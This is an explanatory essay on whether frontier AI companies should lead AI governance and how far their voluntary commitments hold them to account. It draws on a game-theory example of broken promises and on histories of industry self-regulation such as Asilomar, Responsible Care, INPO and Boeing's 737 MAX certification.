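# Whether AI developers should guide long-term AI governance, and how far their voluntary commitments hold them to account

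## The case for and against letting AI developers lead

AI governance is the set of norms, laws and institutions that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable models. Policy writers call them frontier developers. Since the mid-2010s, these companies have published principles, signed pledges alongside governments and written their own safety documents. Much of this consists of voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law required. People who study the field disagree about whether the companies should guide future AI governance and about what holds them to their promises. In September 2026, President Trump and AI executives announced a voluntary accord at the White House. It would bind the companies morally but not legally, according to WBOI's *Former federal regulator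 says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026).

The argument was made before the accord, in Jade Leung's 2018 talk *Why companies should be leading on AI governance*. Leung, then a researcher at Oxford, made an unusually full case for letting companies lead. She defined governance as the norms, processes and institutions that channel a group of actors towards solving a global or transnational collective action problem. In such a problem, everybody would gain from cooperating, but each does better by leaving the effort to others. She said the goal was the robust, safe and beneficial development of advanced AI, and admitted that nobody yet knew how safe is safe enough or who should get the benefits.

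Long-term AI governance has to outlast today's products and deal with more capable systems. People must start on it before they know what those systems will be like. Leung therefore wanted the early arrangements to stay open to revision and to involve people with a wide enough range of views.

### Three jobs inside the word "lead"

A company can supply knowledge, such as test results, incident reports or an engineer's explanation of what a model can do. It can draft rules, for instance by writing a technical standard that a regulator later adopts. It can also decide how much risk is acceptable and whether a given model passes, and punish whoever breaks the rules. In self-regulation, an industry does all of this itself. In co-regulation, industry writes or applies the rules under a public authority that can reject or enforce them. In independent regulation, a body that the companies do not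 control sets and enforces the rules.

Other American industries divide oversight between private bodies and government. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, from the newsletter fathomai, gives the example of FINRA, the private body that polices stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Another example is fire safety, where a private association writes the codes and state fire marshals adopt them into law. The private overseers bring expertise, but only government can license them or revoke their licences. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) similarly separates learning about new risks from imposing binding rules with penalties.

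An argument that works for one of these jobs often fails for another. The engineer who trained a model is the right person to ask how it behaves, but that gives her no special standing to say how much danger other people should live with. In October 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for the technology's benefits. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) objected that executives like Altman cannot be trusted to weigh those harms against the benefits. The two sides could agree on every fact about the models and still disagree about who should make that judgment.

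### The argument for developers

The case for company leadership rests on five premises:

1. Developers know more than anyone else about what their systems can do and where the technology is heading.
2. Rules that outsiders write go out of date quickly.
3. Governments lack the staff to write better ones.
4. Companies can act before laws pass, and across borders.
5. Companies have reasons, or outsiders can give them reasons, to act in the public interest.

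These premises imply that developers should lead, at least while the rules are taking shape. Leung included the premise about incentives, which people who repeat the argument tend to drop. The conclusion needs it, because a quick, global and well-informed company with the wrong aims would make a poor guide. Leung also claimed less than her title suggests. She said private leadership is not sufficient by itself, because companies cannot pass laws and outside groups are often needed to monitor compliance well.

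AI developers know much more about their technology than regulators or the public do, a gap economists call information asymmetry. Emma Hatheway reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, argued in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) that only people with access to the chips can do the research needed to hold the labs to account. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson called Congress "obviously less qualified" than the developers to write the rules, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech Bros 'Regulate Themselves'*.

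Representative Ted Lieu answered that, by Johnson's reasoning, Congress could never have legislated on medicine, energy or aircraft. A more exact reply is that a state can require companies to produce information. Hatheway's example is the drug industry, where companies must run clinical trials under a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration, and someone outside the company judges the evidence.

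Compulsion is harder to apply, however, to models that companies use in-house and never sell. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026), a regulator cannot independently find out which of these systems exist. It may also need facts such as training compute to establish jurisdiction, but it has no power to demand those facts until it has done so. The paper notes that California and New York provisions require large frontier developers to file confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which narrows the gap for companies the state already knows about.

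*Artificial intelligence and the governance vacuum*, from the University of California's IGCC, points out that even AI developers do not fully understand their systems' capabilities. They scale a model up, watch what emerges and adjust. They still know more than governments do, which is a good reason to question them closely and a fair reason to let them help with drafting, but it does not show that they know enough for anyone to take their word that a system is safe.

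Leung complained that statutes treat technology as if it did not change. Her critics mostly agree. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, had already listed the speed of AI development as the first problem in Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023). In *Governing the AI Transition* (2026), he adds that lawmakers tend to define the future by what they already know. He still wants legislation, because without rules companies act unilaterally in their own interest.

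The best answer probably comes from a reader of Leung's transcript, who suggested that the state can set an outcome instead of listing fixed prohibitions. A company could then choose its own methods, so long as it can demonstrate that it has taken suitable precautions. Such a law would go out of date more slowly than one that names a particular test. It would also let industries define their own best practices, as Hemphill and Longstreet recommend in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*.

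Frazier told Axios that the US government had failed from the outset to recruit and keep technical experts. One reason, the computer scientist David Krueger told Canadian legislators in testimony on openparliament.ca, is that companies can pay much higher salaries because investors are betting on enormous future profits. He said correcting the imbalance would take a long time. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* goes further and argues that nobody in government can or should try to work out the rules.

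But good pay can attract experts. Google has proposed an industry-funded regulator for frontier models, supervised by a federal agency. It would offer competitive salaries to attract specialists, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm*. The Los Angeles Times essay on nuclear power also argues that there are enough worried engineers to staff a well-designed system of peer review if the pay is good. A shortage of civil servants is therefore a reason to spend money, unless the money would come too late, in which case it becomes a reason to hand over decisions.

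One argument for letting developers lead is that they can act sooner than governments and across borders. Leung gives the example of companies that make DNA to order, which began screening customers for malicious purposes on their own initiative. US policy followed a couple of years later. Multinational firms also already work across jurisdictions, while a national regulator's authority stops at the border. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has made the argument about speed. *AI – Who Must Lead?*, by Barbara Kellerman, quotes Sebastian Mallaby's summary of his case, which is that self-regulation has the best chance of producing a well-funded and technically competent safety team without years of waiting.

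This premise strongly supports early action by developers, but it gives weaker support for permanent control. In the DNA example, the companies moved first and a public rule followed. Operating across borders also doesn't give a company authority over others. It can apply one policy to all of its own offices and still have no power over a rival in the next street.

Leung argued that the profit motive can push companies to act responsibly. They want to avoid clumsy regulation, so they have reason to do in advance what a good regulator would ask. They lose customers and staff when the public is angry with them, and they need a functioning world to sell into. The law professor Aram Gavoor, whom City Journal quotes approvingly, likewise says that companies govern themselves partly to avoid government intervention.

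The whole argument therefore depends on companies fearing the government. The Los Angeles Times essay on nuclear power makes the same observation about finance, biotechnology and aviation, then suggests that AI's biggest problem may be that Washington has lost the ability to intervene credibly. Relying on fear of government is in some tension with the premise that government is weak. The two ideas don't quite contradict each other, because companies can fear a state that intervenes clumsily, though not one that fails to act.

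The developers rarely ask outright for the deciding role. They mostly claim the right to supply the knowledge and do a large share of the drafting. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Altman told heads of government, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," while Hassabis asked for a US-led standards body. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) called the proposal self-serving but worth accepting once governments had added civil society and enforcement. Kent Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, asks on Google's behalf for an industry-backed organisation under federal oversight. By July, Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei all wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

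### The objections

The opposing argument also has premises:

1. Developers profit from the systems they would be judging.
2. Nobody elected them.
3. No outsider can punish them for breaking a rule they made for themselves.
4. Rules that today's leading companies write will tend to protect today's leading companies.

Its conclusion is that developers should not decide or enforce, and that whatever they draft needs a check from outside.

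One argument against letting AI developers lead is that they have a conflict of interest. Gabriela Ramos, in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, writes that companies that profit from their products should not be the only ones assessing the risks and choosing how much of it society accepts. This still leaves them a part in the assessment. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that Anthropic should put off its planned stock market listing until Congress has legislated. According to the article, Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over a decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable. With those commitments, and shareholders to answer to each quarter once it is listed, a pause would be very expensive for the company, even if its own safety staff recommended one.

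The best reply is Leung's argument that a catastrophe would ruin the company too. This is persuasive for disasters that would hurt the developer, but much less so for harms that fall on other people or arrive slowly. When an audience member asked why companies had not fixed bias in their algorithms, Leung answered that the right pressure had perhaps not formed, and that people found the harm hard to define and measure.

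In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, a Brookings piece of September 2026, Wheeler evaluates efforts to regulate frontier AI and stresses the need to ensure that labs make decisions in the public interest. Meeting that standard takes more than good technical work, because a lab could run excellent tests and still make bad decisions about what to do with the results.

One objection is that AI developers have no public mandate to lead. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, Wheeler writes that "power does not regulate itself" and asks whether those who wield it or institutions answerable to the public will write the rules. When another of Leung's listeners raised this issue, she replied that one might trade away some democracy for speed and better-designed mechanisms, and that the important labs are few enough for people to lobby their founders one by one. Her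 answer leaves open who is entitled to make that trade.

A reader of the transcript offered a different defence, that companies earn their standing when people choose to buy from them, much as a big shipping firm earns a say in port standards. But a person harmed by an AI system may never have bought anything from its maker. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* warns that although industry norms have the advantage of being quick to write and easy to adapt, governments sometimes turn them into law later without the democratic debate ever having taken place. The fire codes suggest a partial remedy, which is to have an elected authority that can adopt a private draft or send it back.

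**No outside enforcement.** Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can check the explanation and impose a consequence. A company that publishes a report on itself has only done the explaining. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applied six tests from political theory to the voluntary commitments of frontier labs and rated them as failing four and strained on the other two. It found that self-reporting without external verification was the only accountability mechanism, that labs revise their commitments unilaterally, and that no institution could compel a lab to change, delay or withdraw a deployment. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that even an agreement among the labs would not bind them. In 2018, after answering a question about democracy, Leung conceded that her answer did not show how to design recourse in case companies went the wrong way,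 which she called "a problem that I haven't figured out how to solve."

The most useful reply comes from an opponent of self-regulation, Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. She told WBOI that the voluntary accord was "exactly like the fox guarding the henhouse," but in *Slippery slop* she also insists that existing laws apply to AI companies. Product liability law covers defective goods, tort law covers negligence, and consumer protection law covers unfair or deceptive practices. These laws already provide some sanction, but courts are slow and usually need an injury or a deception before they can act. A company that quietly drops a precaution therefore has little to fear from them if no harm results. Common Dreams argues that for the gravest risks, no later payment could make up for the harm, which leaves only checks beforehand.

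**Incumbents.** Regulatory capture is the steering of rules or regulators towards the interests of the industry they are meant to control. The familiar example is companies lobbying on bills that would bind them, but capture can also happen less visibly. Compliance costs can favour incumbents, since a large audit department is a minor expense for the biggest developer but might bankrupt a start-up. Companies can also influence which problems regulators consider, and Tech Policy Press suspects that Google's plan helps to define what counts as an AI problem. Koenig (2026), in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law.

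Lawmakers can address the cost problem by limiting the heaviest duties to large developers, as the filing rules in California and New York do. Capture is harder to prevent, and public bodies are also vulnerable to it. FINRA's rules require public governors to outnumber industry ones, yet the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes lasting concern about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest of their own and the board loses focus on public priorities. The risk of capture is therefore an argument against company control and against trusting a regulator merely because it is formally independent.

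### Why a willing company may not keep its word

A developer that sincerely wants a safety rule may still be unable to keep to it if the rule doesn't bind its competitors. Mark Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it gave up a safety guarantee for new models because unilateral commitments no longer seemed to make sense while competitors pressed ahead. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes an essay in which Amodei described a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* calls the largest firms hostages of one another because one firm's accident could discredit them all.

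An invented example shows the mechanism. Two companies, Alder and Birch, have each promised to hold every new model for eight weeks of outside testing. If both wait, neither gains on the other. If one releases at once while the other waits, the early one takes $400 million of business from its rival. If both release at once, neither gains customers, and each loses $100 million on average because an accident that frightens the public has become more likely. In millions of dollars:

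| | Birch waits | Birch releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder waits** | Alder 0, Birch 0 | Alder −400, Birch +400 |
| **Alder releases at once** | Alder +400, Birch −400 | Alder −100, Birch −100 |

Alder does better by releasing at once, whatever Birch does. If Birch waits, breaking the promise gains Alder 400. If Birch does not wait, breaking it cuts Alder's loss from 400 to 100, a gain of 300. Birch reasons the same way, so both release and end up at −100, when they could have had 0 by waiting. Either company would vote for a rule that bound them both, though neither keeps the promise on its own.

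A simple condition says what would change this. A company that cares only about money keeps a promise when

p × F + R ≥ G

Here p is the chance that someone detects the breach, F is the fine that follows, and G is the gain from breaking the promise. R is the reputational loss the company expects, already discounted for the chance that nobody notices. If R is $60 million and there is no law, there is no fine, and 60 is far less than either 300 or 400, so Alder breaks its word. A fine of $500 million with a one-in-five chance of detection raises the left side to 0.2 × 500 + 60 = 160, which is still too little. A legislature could raise the fine to $1.7 billion, since 0.2 × 1,700 + 60 = 400. Or it could keep the fine at $500 million and put inspectors inside the company, which would raise the chance of detection to 0.7. The left side would then be 0.7 × 500 + 60 = 410, and Alder would wait.

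Information asymmetry lowers p. If outsiders cannot tell whether a company ran its tests, even a large fine deters very little. F is zero for a purely voluntary promise, although state laws may since have attached fines to some published ones, and raising a fine beyond what the company can pay adds no deterrence. R shrinks when every rival has broken the same promise, because disappointed customers have no better company to switch to. The condition also assumes that the promise does not change. A company that may rewrite its own commitment can avoid breaking it, and suffers only whatever embarrassment the new wording causes.

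This calculation leaves out conscience. As Leung said, some companies plausibly care a good deal about safety and some really do not. Those that do not can get away with it. A scrupulous company behaves as though G were smaller, but under enough competition it may still break its promise.

Several remedies would bind all the rivals at once. Thomas would have the industry write binding rules under government oversight. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats the matter as a free-rider problem and would require developers to buy insurance, with the insurer as common enforcer. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* calls for an enforceable agreement on uniform standards. A private pact among competitors to slow down could violate competition law, which is why Amodei has asked for an antitrust exemption. All of these need a public authority to mandate the insurance,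 approve the rules or grant the exemption. Competitive pressure gives developers their best excuse for breaking promises and is also a strong reason not to leave enforcement to them.

### What evidence could settle

Several of the premises are matters of fact. Anyone with the figures can compare pay and staff numbers in government and industry, and dates show whether companies acted before legislatures did. Researchers can also test whether outsiders' rules become outdated by comparing how long statutes and company policies last and why they were changed. If a company rewrites a policy after learning something new about its models, that supports the case for flexible private rules, but if it does so because a deadline is close, that supports the objection about conflict of interest.

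If a company gave up nothing to keep a promise, keeping it is weak evidence that voluntary commitments constrain the company. The informative cases are those in which a company gave up revenue or time to keep a promise, or refused to. Outsiders have trouble identifying these cases because usually only the company knows what it would gain by breaking the promise. The chance of detection is a little easier to study, by looking at the breaches that came to light and who found them. Regulatory capture is harder still to study. Researchers can compare what companies asked for with what legislators passed, but a match might mean that the companies were influential or that they were right.

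Even if AI companies kept every promise they made, that record would not give them a mandate to lead. It would reduce the drawbacks of Leung's trade-off between democracy and speed, but a citizen could still reasonably reject that trade-off.

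## Before 2023: self-regulation in other industries and the first AI principles

Biologists, chemical companies and nuclear utilities wrote safety rules for themselves decades before AI developers did, and some of their programmes ran long enough for researchers to measure the results, which were mixed. Self-regulation worked best where outsiders could detect and penalise breaches.

### Asilomar

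In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Some of them worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to hold off on the riskiest experiments. The committee had no power to enforce this pause, but scientists widely observed it.

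About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. A researcher might have to work behind physical barriers, or use a weakened strain of bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They also recommended that nobody attempt the most dangerous experiments yet.

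The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of this research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. Universities had to follow them to keep their NIH grants. After Martin Cline of UCLA tried an unapproved gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980, the NIH took away part of his funding. Companies that took no federal money could legally ignore the guidelines, although they generally promised to comply. Congress debated bills that would have bound these companies but passed none.

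The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, as evidence accumulated that the original fears were exaggerated. This supports part of Leung's case, because the experts acted before a legislature could have and their rules were easy to revise. But most of the people at Asilomar were academics, who might miss a discovery because of a delay but had no shareholders and no product to launch. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, and the public had little say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents reviewed it.

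### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Few people distinguished one chemical company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

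The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Companies had to run certain activities and employ certain specialists, but they set their own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a member for persistent failure but had never done so.

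King and Lenox tested whether this worked by comparing members with non-members among about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

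Large factories emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated how much a factory of a given size would normally emit in each year and branch of the industry. They scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate, then averaged the scores of each company's factories, giving larger ones more weight. They wanted to know whether members' scores improved faster than nonmembers'.

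Members of the programme started out dirtier than similar non-members and, in the simpler of two analyses, improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but the improvement sped up after 1990 mostly among companies outside the programme. In a stricter analysis, which compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That analysis had little data to draw on, because it depended on the few companies that joined or left. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

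Their comparison has a weakness because companies choose whether to join. A company that finds pollution hard to cut may join because it needs the good reputation, so slow progress among members could reflect which companies joined rather than the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by looking for factors that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. If Dow Chemical faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join, and all its plants become members. The pressure in New Jersey does not directly affect emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from membership. The method assumes that cleaner techniques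 do not spread easily between a company's plants.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that plants in the programme emitted 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants outside it. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 percent a year, so membership offset roughly four years of cuts. In their earlier draft, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, the main estimate ranged from a 2 percent cut to a 12 percent rise. The size of the increase therefore depends a good deal on the method, but neither version gives much reason to think the programme made the average member cleaner.

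The findings on accidents differ from those on pollution. The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69 percent. A different statistical method put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still avoid about $180 million in losses a year. One plausible reason for the difference between accidents and pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, Leung's argument from self-interest holds better for accidents than for pollution.

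King and Lenox had suggested that "informed outsiders" might need to check and punish the members. The industry partly agreed, and in 2002 it announced that it would require outside certification. According to Quality Digest, members who objected doubted that the new approach improved performance and did not want another audit. When the Duke Chronicle reported the pollution research in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had already replaced the old codes. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

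Later studies, which tested the effect of making certification compulsory in 2005, were less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and detected no average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect.

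The most likely explanation is that the auditors checked companies' procedures rather than their emissions. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care* page, members must certify a management system and undergo an outside audit. A company earns this certificate by showing that it has procedures for setting goals and reviewing progress, which it can do even if its emissions are high. Similarly, an auditor who confirms that an AI developer has a process for testing its models has not shown that the models are safe.

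### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The best-known success of industry self-regulation began after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to obeying stricter federal ones. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which relies on inspections and peer pressure. It issues no regulations and has no legal authority over the utilities, as GAO, the US Congress's auditor, noted in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991).

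The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. At that time, a team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry. People who joined for a single inspection could not come from the utility under review. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and one or two more writing and reviewing its report. The utilities paid for INPO to match industry salaries, so it avoided the shortage of expertise that many government agencies face.

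Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president took the chief executives of all 26 utilities into a private room and told them one another's grades. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot, and a 5 meant shutting the plant down. At dinner afterwards, INPO recognized the plants with a 1 in front of everyone.

Chemical executives also met and put pressure on one another, with much weaker results. INPO, however, was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can fine a utility or order it to close a reactor. INPO tells the NRC when it finds serious problems at a plant. From 1984, INPO's inspectors repeatedly reported trouble at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The owner's answers did not satisfy INPO. The NRC ordered a shutdown, an industry panel that INPO convened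 condemned the owner's plan for restarting, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. According to the oil spill commission, other utilities took INPO seriously from then on.

The utilities' shared insurer, which covers damage to the plants and the cost of replacing lost power, also charges less for sites with good INPO grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would risk losing its cover. However, GAO found in 1991 that the companies insuring the industry's liability to other people did not receive INPO's reports. The discount therefore rewarded a utility for protecting its own property, which usually but not always protects people nearby too.

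According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the utilities committed themselves to INPO because they knew that one bad accident could damage them all. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. Good operations also saved money directly. In Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026), an INPO executive puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million.

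In terms of the earlier condition for keeping a promise, INPO's inspectors made a breach more likely to be detected, the NRC and the insurer raised the penalty, and the annual meeting raised the reputational loss. The savings from fewer shutdowns lowered the gain from cutting corners. Before 2002, Responsible Care relied mainly on the reputational pressure of meetings.

A shared reputation can also tempt an industry to hide things. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recounts a lawsuit that the owner of Three Mile Island brought against the reactor's manufacturer. As embarrassing facts about both companies began to come out, the other utilities pressed them to settle. King and Lenox see the same danger in the chemical industry, where a trade association can protect its members by improving their image without reducing their pollution.

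INPO keeps its reports confidential, which leaves the public less informed. Its officials told GAO that publicity would make utilities defensive and less candid. GAO counted about a dozen cases in two years in which the NRC decided not to publish a safety warning because INPO had already told the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such warnings anyway. It found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although in 1982 the agency had cut back one type of inspection because INPO was doing similar work.

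The evidence for INPO's success is also weaker than its reputation suggests. Since Three Mile Island, American plants have become more reliable, workers have received less radiation, and the country has had no comparable accident. But every US nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules at about the same time. INPO and the NRC also both missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

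### Boeing and the 737 MAX

A regulator can also delegate so much to a company that it has little control left. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new aircraft design, and it has long let manufacturers' engineers do part of the work on its behalf. The oil spill commission had cited these engineers and INPO as examples of self-policing. The FAA used to choose the engineers individually and deal with them directly, but in 2005 it created a system that let approved manufacturers select and manage them. Boeing eventually had about 1,500 such representatives, while the FAA office that supervised the company had a few dozen staff.

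Boeing was then developing the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus. It wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a signal from a single sensor. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

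False sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In its final report in September 2020, the House transportation committee described a conflict of interest inside Boeing's delegated unit. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the unit's representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure. Several representatives also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

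The Boeing representatives had the expertise that the argument for developers relies on, but they worked for managers who had to deliver the aircraft on time. In the US Navy's submarine safety programme, by contrast, a manager responsible for cost and schedule may choose only among designs that an independent technical authority has approved. According to the oil spill commission, the Navy had not lost a submarine certified under the programme since it began in 1963.

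The FAA also failed when it let the MAX keep flying after the first crash, even though its own analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve each representative individually and forbids manufacturers to interfere with them. The law kept delegation, presumably because the FAA could not have done all the work itself.

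### Which conditions AI developers meet

AI developers resemble the nuclear utilities in two ways. Only a small number of companies train frontier models, so they can more easily reach an agreement and notice who is breaking it. They also have plenty of money to fund a body like INPO.

It is less clear that AI developers would all suffer from one company's accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that business customers find it hard to judge the risks of a particular AI system, so they have reason to rely on the reputation of its maker or of the whole industry. A serious accident might then drive them away from every developer. No AI accident on the scale of Three Mile Island had happened when the paper came out, so this was a guess. Customers might equally well move to a rival that seemed more careful.

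Before 2023, no US agency licensed AI models as the NRC licenses nuclear plants, so a private inspectorate that found a dangerous model could not have turned to a regulator with the power to order its withdrawal. Insurance was also limited. Even in late 2025, the available policies covered small and medium accidents but not catastrophes. The oil spill commission warned against relying on industry promises without a public authority behind them, and gave coal ash as an example. US electric utilities had adopted a voluntary plan for coal ash while the federal government held back from regulating it. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

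Competition is probably the biggest difference. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox cite, noted that government regulation had reduced competition among the nuclear utilities. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs did not usually lose customers to a utility in the next state, whereas an AI start-up that delays a model might lose them to a rival. The insurance paper draws on an economic model in which a company can fail either because of an accident or because its business does badly. If business failure is the greater danger, the company spends less on safety. Many AI companies were losing large sums and needed fast growth to keep their investors, so falling behind was a more immediate threat than a rare disaster. The same paper predicts that they will invest in fixing frequent errors, which customers notice, and neglect catastrophic risks.

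INPO's inspectors also worked with fairly stable technology, since US reactors stay in one place and use a small number of known designs. The oil spill commission thought INPO would be harder to copy in the oil industry because drilling technology is varied and companies fear showing trade secrets to competitors. Both problems are at least as serious in AI, where the technology can change substantially in two years, the interval between INPO's inspections.

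*Beyond Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the technical side. It rates how well 20 tools for governing AI systems in use would work under four kinds of governance, and industry self-regulation scores lowest. Three of the tools fail altogether under self-regulation because they need a trusted outside body to vouch for the results. One tool, monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, is rated as better suited to self-regulation than to the alternatives. According to the paper, the industry could also improve its score by setting up accredited laboratories or independent auditors.

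INPO is now having trouble getting new companies to join. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a US government programme for new reactors, many with Silicon Valley founders, had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. Meanwhile, the NRC was planning fewer inspections of existing plants, citing the industry's strong safety culture as one reason. If that culture depends partly on the NRC, as the Peach Bottom case suggests, fewer inspections would weaken it.

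### AI principles and ethics boards

The first AI commitments had none of INPO's means of enforcement. In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation meant to study and share good practice. Civil society groups and academics joined, and people from outside the companies took half the board seats. Members endorsed a set of general tenets, but the Partnership had no inspectors or penalties.

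The Partnership on AI produced some useful work, including support for a public database of AI incidents. But the digital rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. The Partnership continued to publish guidance.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, held an AI conference at Asilomar, modelled on the biologists' meeting. The participants agreed on 23 principles, which Altman and Hassabis signed. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The biologists' recommendations had become binding on grant recipients when the NIH made them a condition of funding, but the AI companies did not depend on a public funder that could do the same.

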